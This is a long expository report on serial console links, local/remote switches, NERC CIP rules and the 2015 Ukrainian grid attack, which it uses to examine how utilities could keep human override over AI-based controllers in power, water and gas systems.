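# Serial console access to industrial controllers as a precedent for human override of AI controllers in power, water and gas systems

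## Controllers without screens, serial links and ways to override them

Power, water and gas utilities run equipment at many unstaffed sites. A small computer at each site takes measurements, operates the breakers, valves or pumps, and reports to a control centre that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Many of these computers are headless controllers, which have no screen or keyboard, and technicians connect to them through a port or a network. For decades the usual port has been a serial port, which sends data one bit at a time between a few devices. Utilities have kept serial equipment running long after offices stopped using it.

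Some utilities now also use controllers based on artificial intelligence (AI) and must decide how a person can take back control from one. The old practice of using serial links looks like a possible model because it offers a slow, simple path that people control. Its value as a model depends on where such a path connects between the operator and the machinery.

### From the control room to the breaker

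Engineers describe automatic control as a loop, which the US standards institute NIST explains in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller works out a response from the measurement and a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker changes the process. Control-centre staff use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to monitor and command many such loops at remote sites.

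The device at the other end is usually a remote terminal unit (RTU), a controller at an unstaffed site that reports measurements to a control centre and carries out its commands. According to Dolezilek's *Power System Automation*, a 1999 primer from the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, a dedicated pair of copper wires connects each contact and measuring device on the site to the RTU, and a serial port carries data out and commands in. A programmable logic controller (PLC) has much the same wiring, but engineers program it to run the local process by its own logic, for instance to keep the water in a tank between two levels.

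*Supervisory Control* (Ahmad, 2026) describes how an operator opens a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that interrupts the current on a power line. The operator selects the breaker on a screen. The software checks that the operator has authority over it, that nobody has blocked it for maintenance and that no other console is operating it, then shows a confirmation window. The SCADA server sends the command to the RTU or PLC, where an output card energises one channel. The channel closes an interposing relay (a small electrically operated switch), whose contacts complete the circuit that moves the breaker. Hard-wired interlocks can still block the movement at this last stage. Two status signals then travel back up the chain and update the operator's screen. They should have opposite values; if they match, the system treats the breaker's status as abnormal.

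On a water main the chain is much the same, with a motorised valve at the end. Often the operator sends a new setpoint instead of an order to open or close the valve, and the PLC moves the valve to reach it. The control centre receives the result when it next polls the site, which it does every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example.

A protective relay in a substation senses a disturbance, such as a short circuit, and trips the breaker by itself. In *The Power of Modern Relays Enables Fundamental Changes in Protection and Control*, Thompson ranks protection above automation, metering and remote control because a power system can run without those three but not without protection. Modern relays are programmable computers, and designers have given them metering and control duties as well. In newer substations, the operator's command therefore often goes as a digital message to the protective relay,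 which operates the breaker through its own output contact. This saves equipment, but it also means that a single relay may handle a line's protection, remote control and local control.

### Console, telecontrol link and manual operation

"Serial access" to this equipment can mean two different things, and neither is the same as working the equipment by hand.

A serial console is a text session over a serial link through which a person administers a device by reading its settings, changing them and looking through event records. A control centre uses a telecontrol link to poll and command an RTU, often with the protocols DNP3 or IEC 60870-5-101. The two are easily confused because both can run over the same kind of cable, but manufacturers distinguish between them. Cisco's *Connecting and Troubleshooting IoT Devices Using Asynchronous Serial Interfaces* (2020) lists the console ports of its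 industrial routers separately from the serial ports that connect field equipment, and Dolezilek notes that many substation devices need one link for data and control and another for configuration. The distinction is not absolute, because some devices combine the two on one connection, and field staff can operate some of them from a laptop.

Manual operation means people working breakers, valves or pumps directly or from local panels, without remote or automatic control. It is the only one of the three methods that can work when the controller has failed. A console session runs on the controller's own processor, and a telecontrol command needs that processor to receive the message and energise the output. Neither helps if the processor has failed or an intruder has corrupted its software, even if the cable is intact.

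Local control panels that look alike can differ in whether they still work during a failure, and only the wiring diagram shows the difference. In older substations, Thompson explains, the control handle on the panel is relatively independent of the remote path. In an integrated design, the buttons on the front of the relay may act through the relay's internal logic, in which case they fail when the relay does. Where a single relay carries both local and remote control, Thompson recommends separate pushbuttons that can open the breaker even with the relay out of service.

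Operating a whole grid manually depends mostly on people and telephones. Staff of the US energy regulator, FERC (2017), working with the reliability body NERC, studied how eight volunteer power companies and grid operators would restart the system after a blackout if SCADA were also lost. All eight expected to be able to restart it by sending crews to substations. The crews would follow spoken instructions to switch equipment and would report voltages to the control room, where staff would mark up paper diagrams of the network. Some of the companies assign people to track the breakers with coloured pins.

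### Where a learned controller sits

A learned controller, such as one built on a language model, gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. Most automation in utilities is not learned. An engineer wrote the rules in a PLC, and another engineer can read them. A trained model is harder to interpret. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that staff may struggle to understand how a model reached a decision, and so to diagnose its errors. A technician can check a relay's settings one by one in a console session, but a similar session would reveal much less about a neural network.

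The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard ranking of industrial computers from field equipment up to the business office.

| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs and RTUs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
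| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow, data analysis and threat detection |

Predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

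For override, what happens to a learned controller's output matters more than the level at which the software runs. If the controller only advises, a person decides whether to act on its recommendations. Overriding it takes no special equipment, although operators who have relied on it for years may have lost the judgement needed to disagree with it. If it changes setpoints, it sends them to a conventional controller that runs the loop. A person can then freeze or replace the setpoint while the conventional controller keeps the plant working. Override is hardest when a learned controller drives equipment directly, because switching it off leaves the valve or breaker without control unless a person or a fallback controller (a simpler, conventional one) takes over.

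CISA makes a coarser distinction, between passive and active systems, and urges caution with active ones because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It wants operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, and to build in ways to return the process to traditional automation or manual control. Traditional automation requires a working conventional controller, while manual control requires staff who can reach the equipment and know what to do there.

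### Five tests for an override channel

An override channel is a way for a person to take command from an automatic controller and keep it. Five tests help judge whether a serial port, a panel or a crew sent by van provides one.

An override path meets the *separation* test if it avoids the network and software it must override. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) sets a strict standard. Physically separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches, routers, repeaters, multiplexers or computers, and nobody should be able to control their backup power from a less critical network. The directorate wrote this to keep control systems apart from office networks, but the same standard makes sense between a learned controller and the channel meant to override it. Inside a substation, Thompson applies a similar rule by routing local control through one relay and remote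 control through another, with no shared cables or communications equipment. A serial cable that ends in a converter on the main network would fail the test.

*Priority* is whether a person's command overrides the controller's. A setpoint typed in by hand is little use if the learned controller overwrites it a minute later. Substations use a local/remote switch for this, and ABB (2014) requires in its training slides that the switch supervise all manual tripping of a breaker. But according to an ABB relay manual hosted on ManualsLib, one such switch, when set for control from the switchyard, blocks every command from elsewhere to change the breaker's position, including trips from the protection. Giving the human complete priority may therefore also block automatic functions that keep people and equipment safe, so the designer has to decide which of those functions should still be able to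 act.

*Reach* means that a command still gets to the equipment when the controller fails. It is different from separation. A private cable from a technician's laptop to an RTU may be separate from every network and still lack reach, because the RTU must be working to act on the command. Thompson's independent pushbuttons have reach with respect to the relay because they still work if it fails, but the breaker's trip coil needs power, which normally comes from the substation battery.

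*Time* matters because a person has to be able to act before harm is done. According to NIST, the cycle times of control loops range from milliseconds to minutes, and people cannot reliably keep up with some of them. Short circuits, for example, have to be cleared faster than a person can act, so protective relays respond automatically. People can deal with slower problems, but customers may wait longer for power. In a worked example, Dolezilek assumes that an operator needs half an hour to reach and work each manual switch. After a fault on one line, customers on the next line wait an hour for power that automatic switches could restore almost at once. In a widespread blackout, delay can also make manual work harder, because substation batteries may run out before power returns. The companies in the FERC study expected recovery to take more than a day, and longer without SCADA, but their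 substation batteries were typically designed to last at least eight hours. Some had installed generators at critical substations for this reason.

The *practice* criterion is whether trained people use and test the path. The same study is less reassuring here, because only a few of the eight had run restoration drills without SCADA. The rest based their confidence largely on plans and on experience with storms. The study team had also picked organisations that it considered competent, so the wider industry may well have been less prepared. Official advice has since become firmer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodic tests that isolate all vital systems together, because a test of one system can miss its dependence on another. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan in safe storage. When a US programme also called CI Fortify was launched, the American Hospital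 Association (2026) reported that it included practising the switch to manual systems. SecurityWeek describes the programme's goal as keeping essential services going in isolation for weeks or even months. CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI, so a utility that adopts a learned controller may need more drills than before to stay equally ready.

A path can do well on some of these tests and badly on others, and long service does not guarantee that it does well on any. Dolezilek observed in 1999 that utilities rarely discard all their existing devices when they upgrade a substation, and that a communications processor can extend the useful life of old devices that lack the latest protocols. A serial port kept in use this way may never have served as an override. It is therefore unclear whether the long record of serial equipment in utilities shows that people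 can keep a separate path to the machinery that works when they need it, or only that old equipment lasts.

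## Serial ports on grid equipment and why utilities kept them

A serial port is most useful to a person standing next to the equipment. On a maintenance visit, a technician unlocks the substation's control house and connects a laptop to the relay or RTU with a short cable. What the technician can do from there depends mainly on a password and a switch on the panel.

### A maintenance visit

ABB's 2001 application note *RS232 Point to Point Connectivity* describes relays with one RS-232 port on the front and others on the back. RS-232 standardizes only the electrical connection, so a technician also has to set the relay and the laptop to the same protocol. The technician sets the relay's protocol with a small keypad on its front, and ABB's configuration program can then connect. An RTU has more ports because it collects data from many devices. *Serial Port Pinout for SAGE RTU 3030 Model*,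 from Schneider Electric, lists 16 RS-232 ports on the back of the RTU, for substation devices or the master station, and a console port on the front.

In a console session, a user's password determines their access level. The relay maker SEL (2008) calls these levels 1, B and 2 in the manual for its SEL-351S relay. Broadly, level 1 allows reading measurements, settings and event records, level B adds operating the breaker, and level 2 adds changing the settings. Settings changed at level 2 stay in force after the technician leaves. They can include the current at which the relay trips and the control logic, which customers can program themselves on SEL-351 relays.

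The technician may share the line with the control centre. One SEL controller runs text and machine protocols over the same line at the same time, so operators keep receiving measurements while a technician downloads an event report. The machine protocol also carries commands to open and close the breaker. This complicates override, because a person who unplugs the cable to stop remote commands also loses the text session.

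Technicians usually block remote commands with the local/remote switch. Before working near a breaker, the technician turns the switch to local so that the control centre can no longer operate that breaker. A switch that physically interrupts the remote command circuit works whatever state the relay's software is in. In other designs, the relay reads the switch's position and rejects remote commands in its own logic, so the block is only as reliable as that logic. Designs also differ in whether the switch blocks a breaker command typed in a console session, and staff need to know how each type of device behaves. Because somebody has to be on site to turn the switch, a utility that wanted to shut out a faulty controller across its whole network would have to visit each substation.

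### Distance and speed

RS-232 connects two devices over a short distance. ABB gives a limit of 50 feet (about 15 metres) for plain copper cable and recommends shielded cable shorter than 10 feet in substations. All the signals use one ground wire as their reference, and stray currents in a substation can make the ground voltage differ between the two ends of the cable.

RS-485 avoids much of this problem by sending each signal as a voltage difference between two wires, so interference that affects both wires equally tends to cancel out. It can cover about 1,200 metres, and the basic standard allows 32 ordinary devices on one pair of wires. It is therefore better for connecting a row of relays to one RTU, while RS-232 suits a laptop at the front panel. However, one faulty device on the shared pair can disrupt communication with all the others. For longer distances, utilities attach modems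 and send the serial data by telephone line, radio, microwave or optical fibre.

Serial ports commonly run at 9,600 bits per second. Each character usually takes ten bits (a start bit, eight data bits and a stop bit), so the link carries 960 characters a second. The longest frame in the telecontrol protocol DNP3 has 292 bytes, made up of a 10-byte header, up to 250 bytes of content and 32 bytes of check codes. The table gives the transmission time for that frame and for messages of other sizes. Its last column uses 19,200 bits per second, the highest speed at which ABB had tested the ports on its relays.

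| Message | Size in bytes | Time at 9,600 bits/s | Time at 19,200 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short command (illustrative) | 30 | 0.03 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Longest DNP3 frame | 292 | 0.3 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Large event record (illustrative) | 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 10-megabyte file | 10,000,000 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 hours |

"Slow" therefore means that the link has low capacity. A short command still arrives too quickly for the operator to notice a delay. Low capacity causes delay only when a message is long or many devices share the line. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-003-10* (2024) states that SCADA systems typically poll their sites at intervals of two seconds or more. At 9,600 bits per second, a line can carry six full DNP3 frames in two seconds, before allowing for the control centre's requests and the pauses between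 messages. A line with thirty relays would need a longer polling cycle or shorter replies.

Some protection messages between relays have to trip a breaker within a few cycles of the alternating current. A full frame sent at 9,600 bits per second is too slow for this, because it takes 18 cycles on a 60-hertz grid.

A serial link's low capacity does not prevent harmful commands. The command to open a breaker is short, and the link delivers it just as fast when the breaker should stay closed. Low capacity is sometimes taken for a form of security because it does make it tedious to copy large amounts of data out of a device or load a large program into it.

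### Why serial equipment lasted

The most obvious reason utilities kept serial ports is that grid equipment lasts a long time and is expensive to replace. The first cybersecurity rules for the North American grid allowed for this. According to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the commission created exceptions in 2008 for old equipment that could not technically comply, so that utilities would not have to retire it early or replace it at great cost. When FERC reviewed those exceptions, the industry still wanted them. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, argued that replacing legacy equipment immediately could disrupt its operation with other systems. FERC accepted that this might threaten reliability and kept a form of exception.

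Utilities also kept serial lines because their timing is predictable. A dedicated line carries little other traffic, so an engineer can work out how long a message will take, as in the table above. On a shared network, the delay depends on what else is being sent. This reason is weaker now that engineers can design Ethernet networks to deliver messages very quickly and dependably. NERC also exempts some time-critical protection messages sent over routable protocols from access controls that would slow them down.

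Familiarity is another reason utilities kept serial ports, though its effect is harder to measure. Staff who have spent years with serial equipment have the cables, software and habits to maintain it, and would need retraining on a new system. Yet ABB described RS-232 to its customers as "perhaps the most utilized and least understood communication interface in use", which suggests that long use did not always bring understanding.

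### How the CIP rules treat serial links

Regulation gave North American utilities another reason to keep their serial links. NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the bulk electric system, roughly the high-voltage grid and the larger power plants, and FERC approves them for the United States. The standards rank control systems as high, medium or low impact by the harm their loss or misuse could cause. They do not apply to waterworks or gas networks, so serial equipment must have survived there for other reasons.

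Under the CIP rules, a system with external routable connectivity (ERC) has to meet many more requirements than one without it, as Alrich (2014) explained on his blog about the rules. A routable protocol, such as the internet protocol, puts addresses on its messages so that they can pass from one network to another. In the definition that FERC quoted in the Federal Register (2025), a system has ERC if a device outside its electronic security perimeter can access it through a two-way routable connection. The perimeter is the logical border around a network that uses a routable protocol. Alrich wrote that a relay with only a serial connection isn't on such a network, so it doesn't need a perimeter.

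The difference is considerable for medium-impact systems. Texas RE (2025), which oversees compliance in much of Texas, lists three duties when a person gets remote access over a routable connection: an intermediate system that screens users before they reach the equipment, encryption up to that system, and multi-factor authentication. FERC has also called for monitoring of traffic inside control networks. FERC's order covered every high-impact system, but medium-impact systems only if they had external routable connectivity, as the public power association APPA (2024) and other trade groups noted.

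At low-impact sites, where most of the regulated systems are, a purely serial connection to the outside needs no electronic access controls. The utility must still control physical access and keep an incident response plan. NERC applies the same exemption where serial traffic crosses a wide-area network in an isolated channel, even if the network also carries routable traffic. Such a link counts as serial for compliance, but its shared equipment would fail the Australian standard for physical separation. A utility may not know whether its link is serial all the way. In industry comments on a proposed revision (NERC, 2023), one contributor pointed out that a serial connection arriving at a converter may already have been turned into internet traffic and back.

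### The dispute over port servers

In the hardest case, which was also very common, a control centre communicates over a routable network with an RTU or a serial device server in a substation, and that device communicates with the relays over serial cables. It was unclear whether the relays had External Routable Connectivity (ERC). Alrich (2015), in *ERC*, called this one of the most vexing questions utilities faced under version 5 of the rules. Some in the industry read a NERC memorandum from that April as saying that any routable stretch between control centre and relay was enough to give the relay ERC.

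Morgan King of WECC, the regional body for the western grid, argued more narrowly that a relay has External Routable Connectivity (ERC) if the box in front of it merely converts routable messages to serial ones, because the relay is still accessible from outside, but not if the box ends the incoming session, authenticates the user and opens a new session with the relay. Alrich agreed, and gave the example of an RTU that polls the relays itself and forwards their data, so that an outside user cannot reach them. He also conceded that he could not define a "protocol break". The same model of RTU can be configured to convert messages or to break the session, so an auditor has to examine how each one works. Two years later, Alrich (2017) reported that the question had come up again at a meeting, this time about multiplexers that accept a routable connection and split it into serial lines to relays.

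King's distinction is more useful for override than the type of cable. A relay that an outsider can reach through a converter is effectively on the network, even if its last few metres of cable are serial. Converters are also a weak point for the operators who depend on them. In 2015, attackers in Ukraine destroyed serial converters, and crews had to restore power by hand.

NERC has since changed the definitions, and in its *CIP Definitions* (2024), interactive remote access includes a session that a person starts over a routable protocol and the utility converts to a non-routable one. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2022) explains the reasoning with the example of an engineer who uses a terminal server to work on a relay's serial port without travelling to the substation. The relay may still have no perimeter of its own, but the engineer's session counts as remote access.

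The new definition excludes communication between systems with no person involved. Commands from a learned controller would presumably be excluded, even if they passed through the same converter to the same relay. Other CIP duties might still apply to the controller, but the definition is about people logging in and does not address how a person should regain control from software.

### Which version applies

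FERC approved these definitions in March 2026 in a package of 11 revised standards, but they are not yet mandatory. ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse*, a guide from another regional body, sets out the timetable for CIP-003, the standard that covers low-impact systems. Version 9, which added controls on vendors' remote access, has been in force since 1 April 2026. Version 10 takes effect with the rest of the package on 1 July 2028, although utilities can adopt the whole package from January 2027. Version 11 follows on 1 July 2029.

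CIP-003-11 will widen the gap between the security requirements for serial and routable sites. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approves new duties to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic at low-impact sites with routable connections. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2024) keeps the earlier conditions for which sites are covered, so the new duties don't apply to purely serial sites. The duty to authenticate remote users before they enter the network also doesn't cover a technician who plugs in a laptop on site, where protection comes from the locked door and any passwords on the device.

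According to the security company Verve Industrial, many utilities avoid some kinds of configuration control on serially connected devices because they fear that the connection needed to update them would create ERC. Verve sells services in this field and has an interest in pointing to the problem, but the rules do create this incentive. A utility can reduce its compliance burden by leaving a relay hard to reach, and may then pay less attention to the relay's settings.

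### Pressure to replace serial links

Other pressures push utilities away from serial. Cisco says substations will take years to migrate from serial to Ethernet, and it sells a card that carries old SCADA traffic over an internet-protocol network in the meantime. Part of the appeal is that utilities can give up costly leased telephone lines. Telephone companies are also retiring the old copper circuits that many of those lines ran on, so some utilities will have to move.

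This kind of conversion can keep the serial port but end its separation from other traffic. The RTU keeps its RS-232 cable and does not need replacing, but its messages now travel over the same network as everything else. External connections are already common even at less important sites. In a 2019 NERC survey, about two-thirds of the respondents with low-impact systems had external connections to them. Maintenance ports are changing too. SEL's data sheet for the SEL-351 relay shows a USB port on the front panel.

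A dial-up maintenance port's separation from the main network can be a weakness as well as an advantage. In an example from the trade magazine T&D World, a substation can be reached through its firewall's Ethernet port or through a modem attached to a serial port on the RTU. The modem line might still work when the main network has failed, which would make it useful in an emergency. But it also bypasses the firewall, so a utility that has forgotten about it has left an unguarded way in. NERC therefore requires access controls on dial-up connections even though they are not routable. Acceptable arrangements include a modem that calls back a known number and one that control room staff have to enable.

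Old serial protocols do little to establish who sent a command. Many use a checksum, which lets the receiver detect a message damaged by electrical noise, but anyone who knows the protocol can calculate a correct checksum for a false message. NERC notes that some grid equipment may still need protocols that send login details in clear text. Stronger protection has long been available. Dolezilek (2004), in *Methods for Securing Substation Relay Communications*, discussed encryption for serial links and observed that the security features already in substation devices often went unused. Utilities could tolerate these weaknesses while the serial cable stayed inside a locked building, but the weaknesses matter much more once a converter connects that cable to a wider network.

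### The console against the five tests

A laptop plugged into the front serial port needs no switch, router or server, so it can work even when the control centre has lost contact with the site. A session through a port server lacks this advantage because it depends on the network.

The console depends on the controller, which is the more serious problem for an override channel. In the devices that SEL describes, the console works without the network, but the built-in microprocessor still has to accept the technician's commands. If an intruder has altered the firmware, the session may even show false readings.

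Computer servers often have something better, a management interface that gives access to the console independently of the main processor, firmware and operating system. Administrators can use it to reach a server that has crashed, and NERC's new definitions include this type of interface. Even this would make a poor override for a breaker, because it gives a person control of the computer, not the machinery. SEL's data sheet shows a better candidate next to the USB port, a separate pair of trip and close pushbuttons of the kind Thompson recommends.

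The local/remote switch determines whether commands from the console take priority over those from the control centre. A technician with the right password can open a breaker from the console, but unless the switch is set to local or something else blocks remote commands, the next command from the control centre may close it again. This would be more likely with a learned controller that sends commands every few seconds than with a human operator.

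The time it takes to transmit a command hardly matters. Dolezilek gives half an hour for an operator to reach and work a manual switch, which is nearly 6,000 times as long as it takes to send a full DNP3 frame at 9,600 bits per second. A utility that wanted a faster human override would gain more from stationing a technician nearby than from installing a faster cable.

Technicians practise using consoles during ordinary maintenance, unlike many emergency procedures. But this teaches them to inspect and configure a device that works. Years of routine visits might not prepare anyone to take control of a substation from a controller that is issuing bad commands.

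### Safeguard or inertia

Substations used serial links long before regulators treated them as a security benefit. ABB's note cites a 1969 edition of the RS-232 standard, and the dispute over ERC arose in the 2010s under version 5 of the CIP rules, so security cannot have been the original reason for installing most of this equipment. Cost, long service life and habit are enough to explain why utilities kept it. They also explain the serial equipment in water and gas utilities, which the CIP rules never covered.

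The rules later gave some utilities a reason to keep the serial links they already had. Keeping them to avoid a set of duties is a deliberate choice, but it doesn't show that a utility wanted to preserve an emergency path. A utility that valued serial links as a safeguard would presumably resist converting them to internet traffic, test them with the main network switched off and keep their configurations under close control. Cisco's migration business and Verve's account of neglected settings suggest that many do otherwise. Intent is clearer in Poland, where serial links are a required barrier.

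A relay that nobody can reach over a network is harder to attack remotely, even if its owner left it unconnected out of inertia. But that benefit comes from keeping people out, whereas an override has to give the right person access to the relay and control of the breaker. None of the reasons utilities had for keeping serial equipment required it to provide that access and control.

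## Ukraine in 2015: converters destroyed, power restored by hand

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also destroyed converters that connected serial equipment in the substations to the control centres. Crews drove out and restored the power within about six hours, using old manual switches. This was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. American senators soon cited it as evidence that old equipment can protect a grid, although the old serial links had not helped.

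### What the operators lost

Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that the attacks began at about 3:30 p.m. All three companies came under attack within 30 minutes of each other, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert based on interviews with the companies' staff. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for control systems, issued the alert in February 2016, before CISA existed. In 2021 the US government updated the alert to attribute the attacks to Russian state hackers.

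Sobczak and Behr describe operators watching intruders move the cursors on their screens and shut down substations. The operators could not stop them because the keyboards and mice on those workstations no longer worked. To delay the recovery, the intruders then erased computers, interrupted the backup power at some data centres and flooded a call centre with calls. One company lost the internal telephone system that connected it to its regional offices and substations.

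Estimates of the number of substations differ. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, and the SANS Institute, a training firm, gives at least 27 but suggests the true number was higher. A longer version of the alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), puts it at more than 50. E-ISAC rated the national impact as low because only a small share of Ukraine's customers lost power, and only for a few hours. The day was also unusually mild for December, and many of the affected districts were used to power cuts.

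The control systems worked as designed. E-ISAC concluded that the malicious software on the companies' computers did not itself cause the outage. The attackers sent ordinary commands to open breakers, and the equipment carried them out. *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, by Lee and Conway, describes the remote opening of breakers as a feature of the system. It says the weakness was that operators could neither detect nor prevent someone else taking control of the system. Lee and Conway both took part in the investigation, and Lee now runs Dragos, which sells industrial security products.

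A faulty learned controller with authority over breakers would cause a similar problem, because its commands would also be valid and come from an approved source. Ukraine was harder in one respect, because the intruders also sabotaged the recovery, which a faulty controller would not be expected to do. ICS-CERT advised all operators to prepare plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. That advice is as useful against a faulty model as against an intruder.

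### Why the converters mattered

The control centres sent commands over a network, but some substation equipment had only serial ports, so a serial device server, or converter, passed messages between the two.

The attackers corrupted the firmware (the built-in software) of some of these converters and of some network routers. ICS-CERT found that neither the companies' technicians nor the manufacturer could repair the devices, so the companies had to replace them.

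An RTU behind a dead converter could still work normally. Its serial port would respond, and it would close the breaker if it received the command, but the control centre could not send one. E-ISAC called this "blowing the bridges", because the companies could not have restored power remotely even if they had recovered their workstations at once. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the converters and the erased hard drives were the main things the attackers effectively destroyed. The power equipment was not seriously damaged, although at least one RTU lost the data on a built-in computer that ran its operator display.

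The serial path therefore failed where the companies had connected it to a network. The North American dispute over port servers was about outsiders reaching a relay through a converter. In Ukraine, the loss of the converters also shut the owners out, and the few metres of serial cable behind each one gave them no protection. A dedicated serial line from the control centre to each substation would not have depended on a converter, but the operators would still have needed a working computer at their end.

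A technician on site could presumably have unplugged the cable from the converter and connected a laptop to the same port for a console session. According to the investigators, crews operated the substations manually instead, which was probably quicker and did not require trusting the electronics.

Spare converters would have shortened the loss of remote control, and E-ISAC advised utilities to consider how many spares they hold for such devices. But a spare already connected to the same network could easily have failed too, because the same corrupted firmware reached converters at several sites within a short time.

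### Restoring power at the substations

The operators took their SCADA systems offline, and the companies sent engineers to run the substations manually. E&E News reported in July 2016 that substations across the three networks still had Soviet-era manual controls. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go" and found the tripped breakers.

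None of the companies had a plan for an attacker using their own control systems against them. ICS-CERT attributes their quick recovery to their experience of operating the network manually. Lee and Conway say this experience came from dealing with equipment that lightning or a broken component had put out of action. The companies therefore did well on the practice test without having practised for this emergency, because frequent ordinary faults had kept the skill in use.

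It probably also helped that the attackers struck regional distribution and most of Ukraine kept its supply. Crews could reconnect their substations to a live network without first restarting power stations. The American companies in the FERC study expected a much slower recovery, but they were considering a widespread blackout.

Switching SCADA off also gave the crews' manual control priority, since remote commands could no longer undo their work. At substations where the converter was dead, nobody could send remote commands, so by cutting the companies off the attackers had probably given up their own control of the breakers too. This helped the crews by luck, because nobody had designed the converters to fail in their favour.

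Telephones were the weakest part of the manual restoration. Crews at substations need instructions from someone who can see the whole network, and at one company the intruders had cut the internal phone lines used to give them. Idaho National Laboratory says the attack on communications temporarily reduced the companies' awareness of what was happening on their networks. Even when a manual switch is entirely separate from the control network, the people who operate it may depend on a telephone exchange that is connected to that network. E-ISAC recommended that utilities set up alternative communications for essential services.

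Manual operation restored power but was far too slow to prevent the outage. Lee and Conway estimate that the 2015 attack took about 20 people and 45 minutes. When attackers cut power to part of Kyiv a year later, they used software that could do comparable work in 45 seconds. No crew could respond in either time. To limit the damage during an attack, control room operators need a way to stop remote commands quickly, before crews set out. E-ISAC advised utilities to rehearse cutting remote access and to prepare an operating mode in which computers they no longer trust cannot send control signals. For a learned controller, the equivalent would be a switch that removes its authority over the equipment, with manual operation or a fallback controller ready to take over.

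### Months without remote control

The companies restored power within hours, but regaining remote control took much longer. All three were still running under constraints when ICS-CERT published its alert in late February 2016. Idaho National Laboratory reports that more than two months after the attack, they were operating the substations manually and could not work the breakers remotely. Lee and Conway put the total loss of automation at almost a year.

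Replacing the converters accounted for only part of the delay. Sobczak and Behr report that the companies also did not trust their networks enough to return to normal operation. Michael Assante of the SANS Institute, who wrote E-ISAC's analysis with two others, told E&E News that a utility can see what a storm has broken but may not know whether an intrusion has left something harmful hidden in its equipment.

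During those months, someone at the substation had to carry out switching operations that a dispatcher had once done remotely in a few seconds. The companies could manage this because they had the staff and each served a single region. A utility that switched off a learned controller after unexplained behaviour might face a similar wait, because its engineers would have to find the cause, or at least rule out a repeat, before switching it back on. An override channel that works for one night may not be practical for a whole season. A conventional fallback controller would make the wait much easier, since the utility would still have automation and would lose only the learned controller's improvements.

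### Did old technology save the grid?

In a press release about a bill to study manual backups, the Office of Senator Jim Risch (2016) made the claim most strongly, crediting Ukraine's manual technology with keeping the attack from doing more harm. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources was more careful in its report on a later version of the bill, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), writing that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

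Crews restored power using switches at the substations that worked without the control system. A substation without such a switch might have stayed without power until somebody brought a new converter or found another way to operate the breaker.

E-ISAC found that the three companies were particularly interesting targets because of their level of automation, which allowed breakers at many substations to be opened remotely. A grid with no remote control could not have suffered this attack. The companies also had manual switches, which shortened the outage.

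The equipment's age also explains less than the claim suggests. The serial equipment was old, but the control room could not use it once the converters were destroyed. The manual switches worked because people could use them to operate the breakers when everything upstream had failed. A new panel with equally independent wiring would have worked too, like the separate pushbuttons that Thompson recommends for modern relays. An operator must also know which breaker to close and when it is safe to do so. Lee and Conway say that people often misread the six-hour recovery as a defensive success, when it was largely due to the operators' skill.

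The attackers opened breakers and destroyed communications equipment, but they left the transformers and lines usable. Manual switching could not have restored supply through a broken transformer. Lee and Conway report that attackers have since targeted protection relays and safety systems to create the conditions for physical damage. The Ukrainian recovery is therefore good evidence about regaining control of intact power equipment, but it provides little evidence about recovery when that equipment is damaged.

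### Could a more automated grid do the same?

ICS-CERT noted that American infrastructure is generally more dependent on automation, and concluded that it needs a comprehensive plan for running or shutting down safely when someone is using the control system to attack it. Marty Edwards, the team's director, told E&E News that it is easier to maintain some manual control with staff in one small region than with staff scattered across several states.

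A company could lack the staff to restore power by hand, the switches they would need, or both. It can hire and train staff within a year or two, but if it has replaced its panels with relays whose buttons work only through software, it has to change equipment at every substation.

The FERC study partly answers the objection, because its participants expected to manage a restart without SCADA. But FERC did not assess a return to normal operations, such as regional markets or automatic control of generation. The Ukrainian companies had to keep operating manually long after they restored power, and the study is weaker evidence that American companies could do that.

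The North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an industry group, has also looked at this longer problem. It studied how utilities would keep operating after losing both their main and backup control systems, and called this a "Spare Tire" approach. Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, was more confident. E&E News quotes him saying the industry could run manually because "we used to do it". Past experience shows that a grid can work this way, but not that a company that has since removed the staff and switches could quickly go back to it.

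### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

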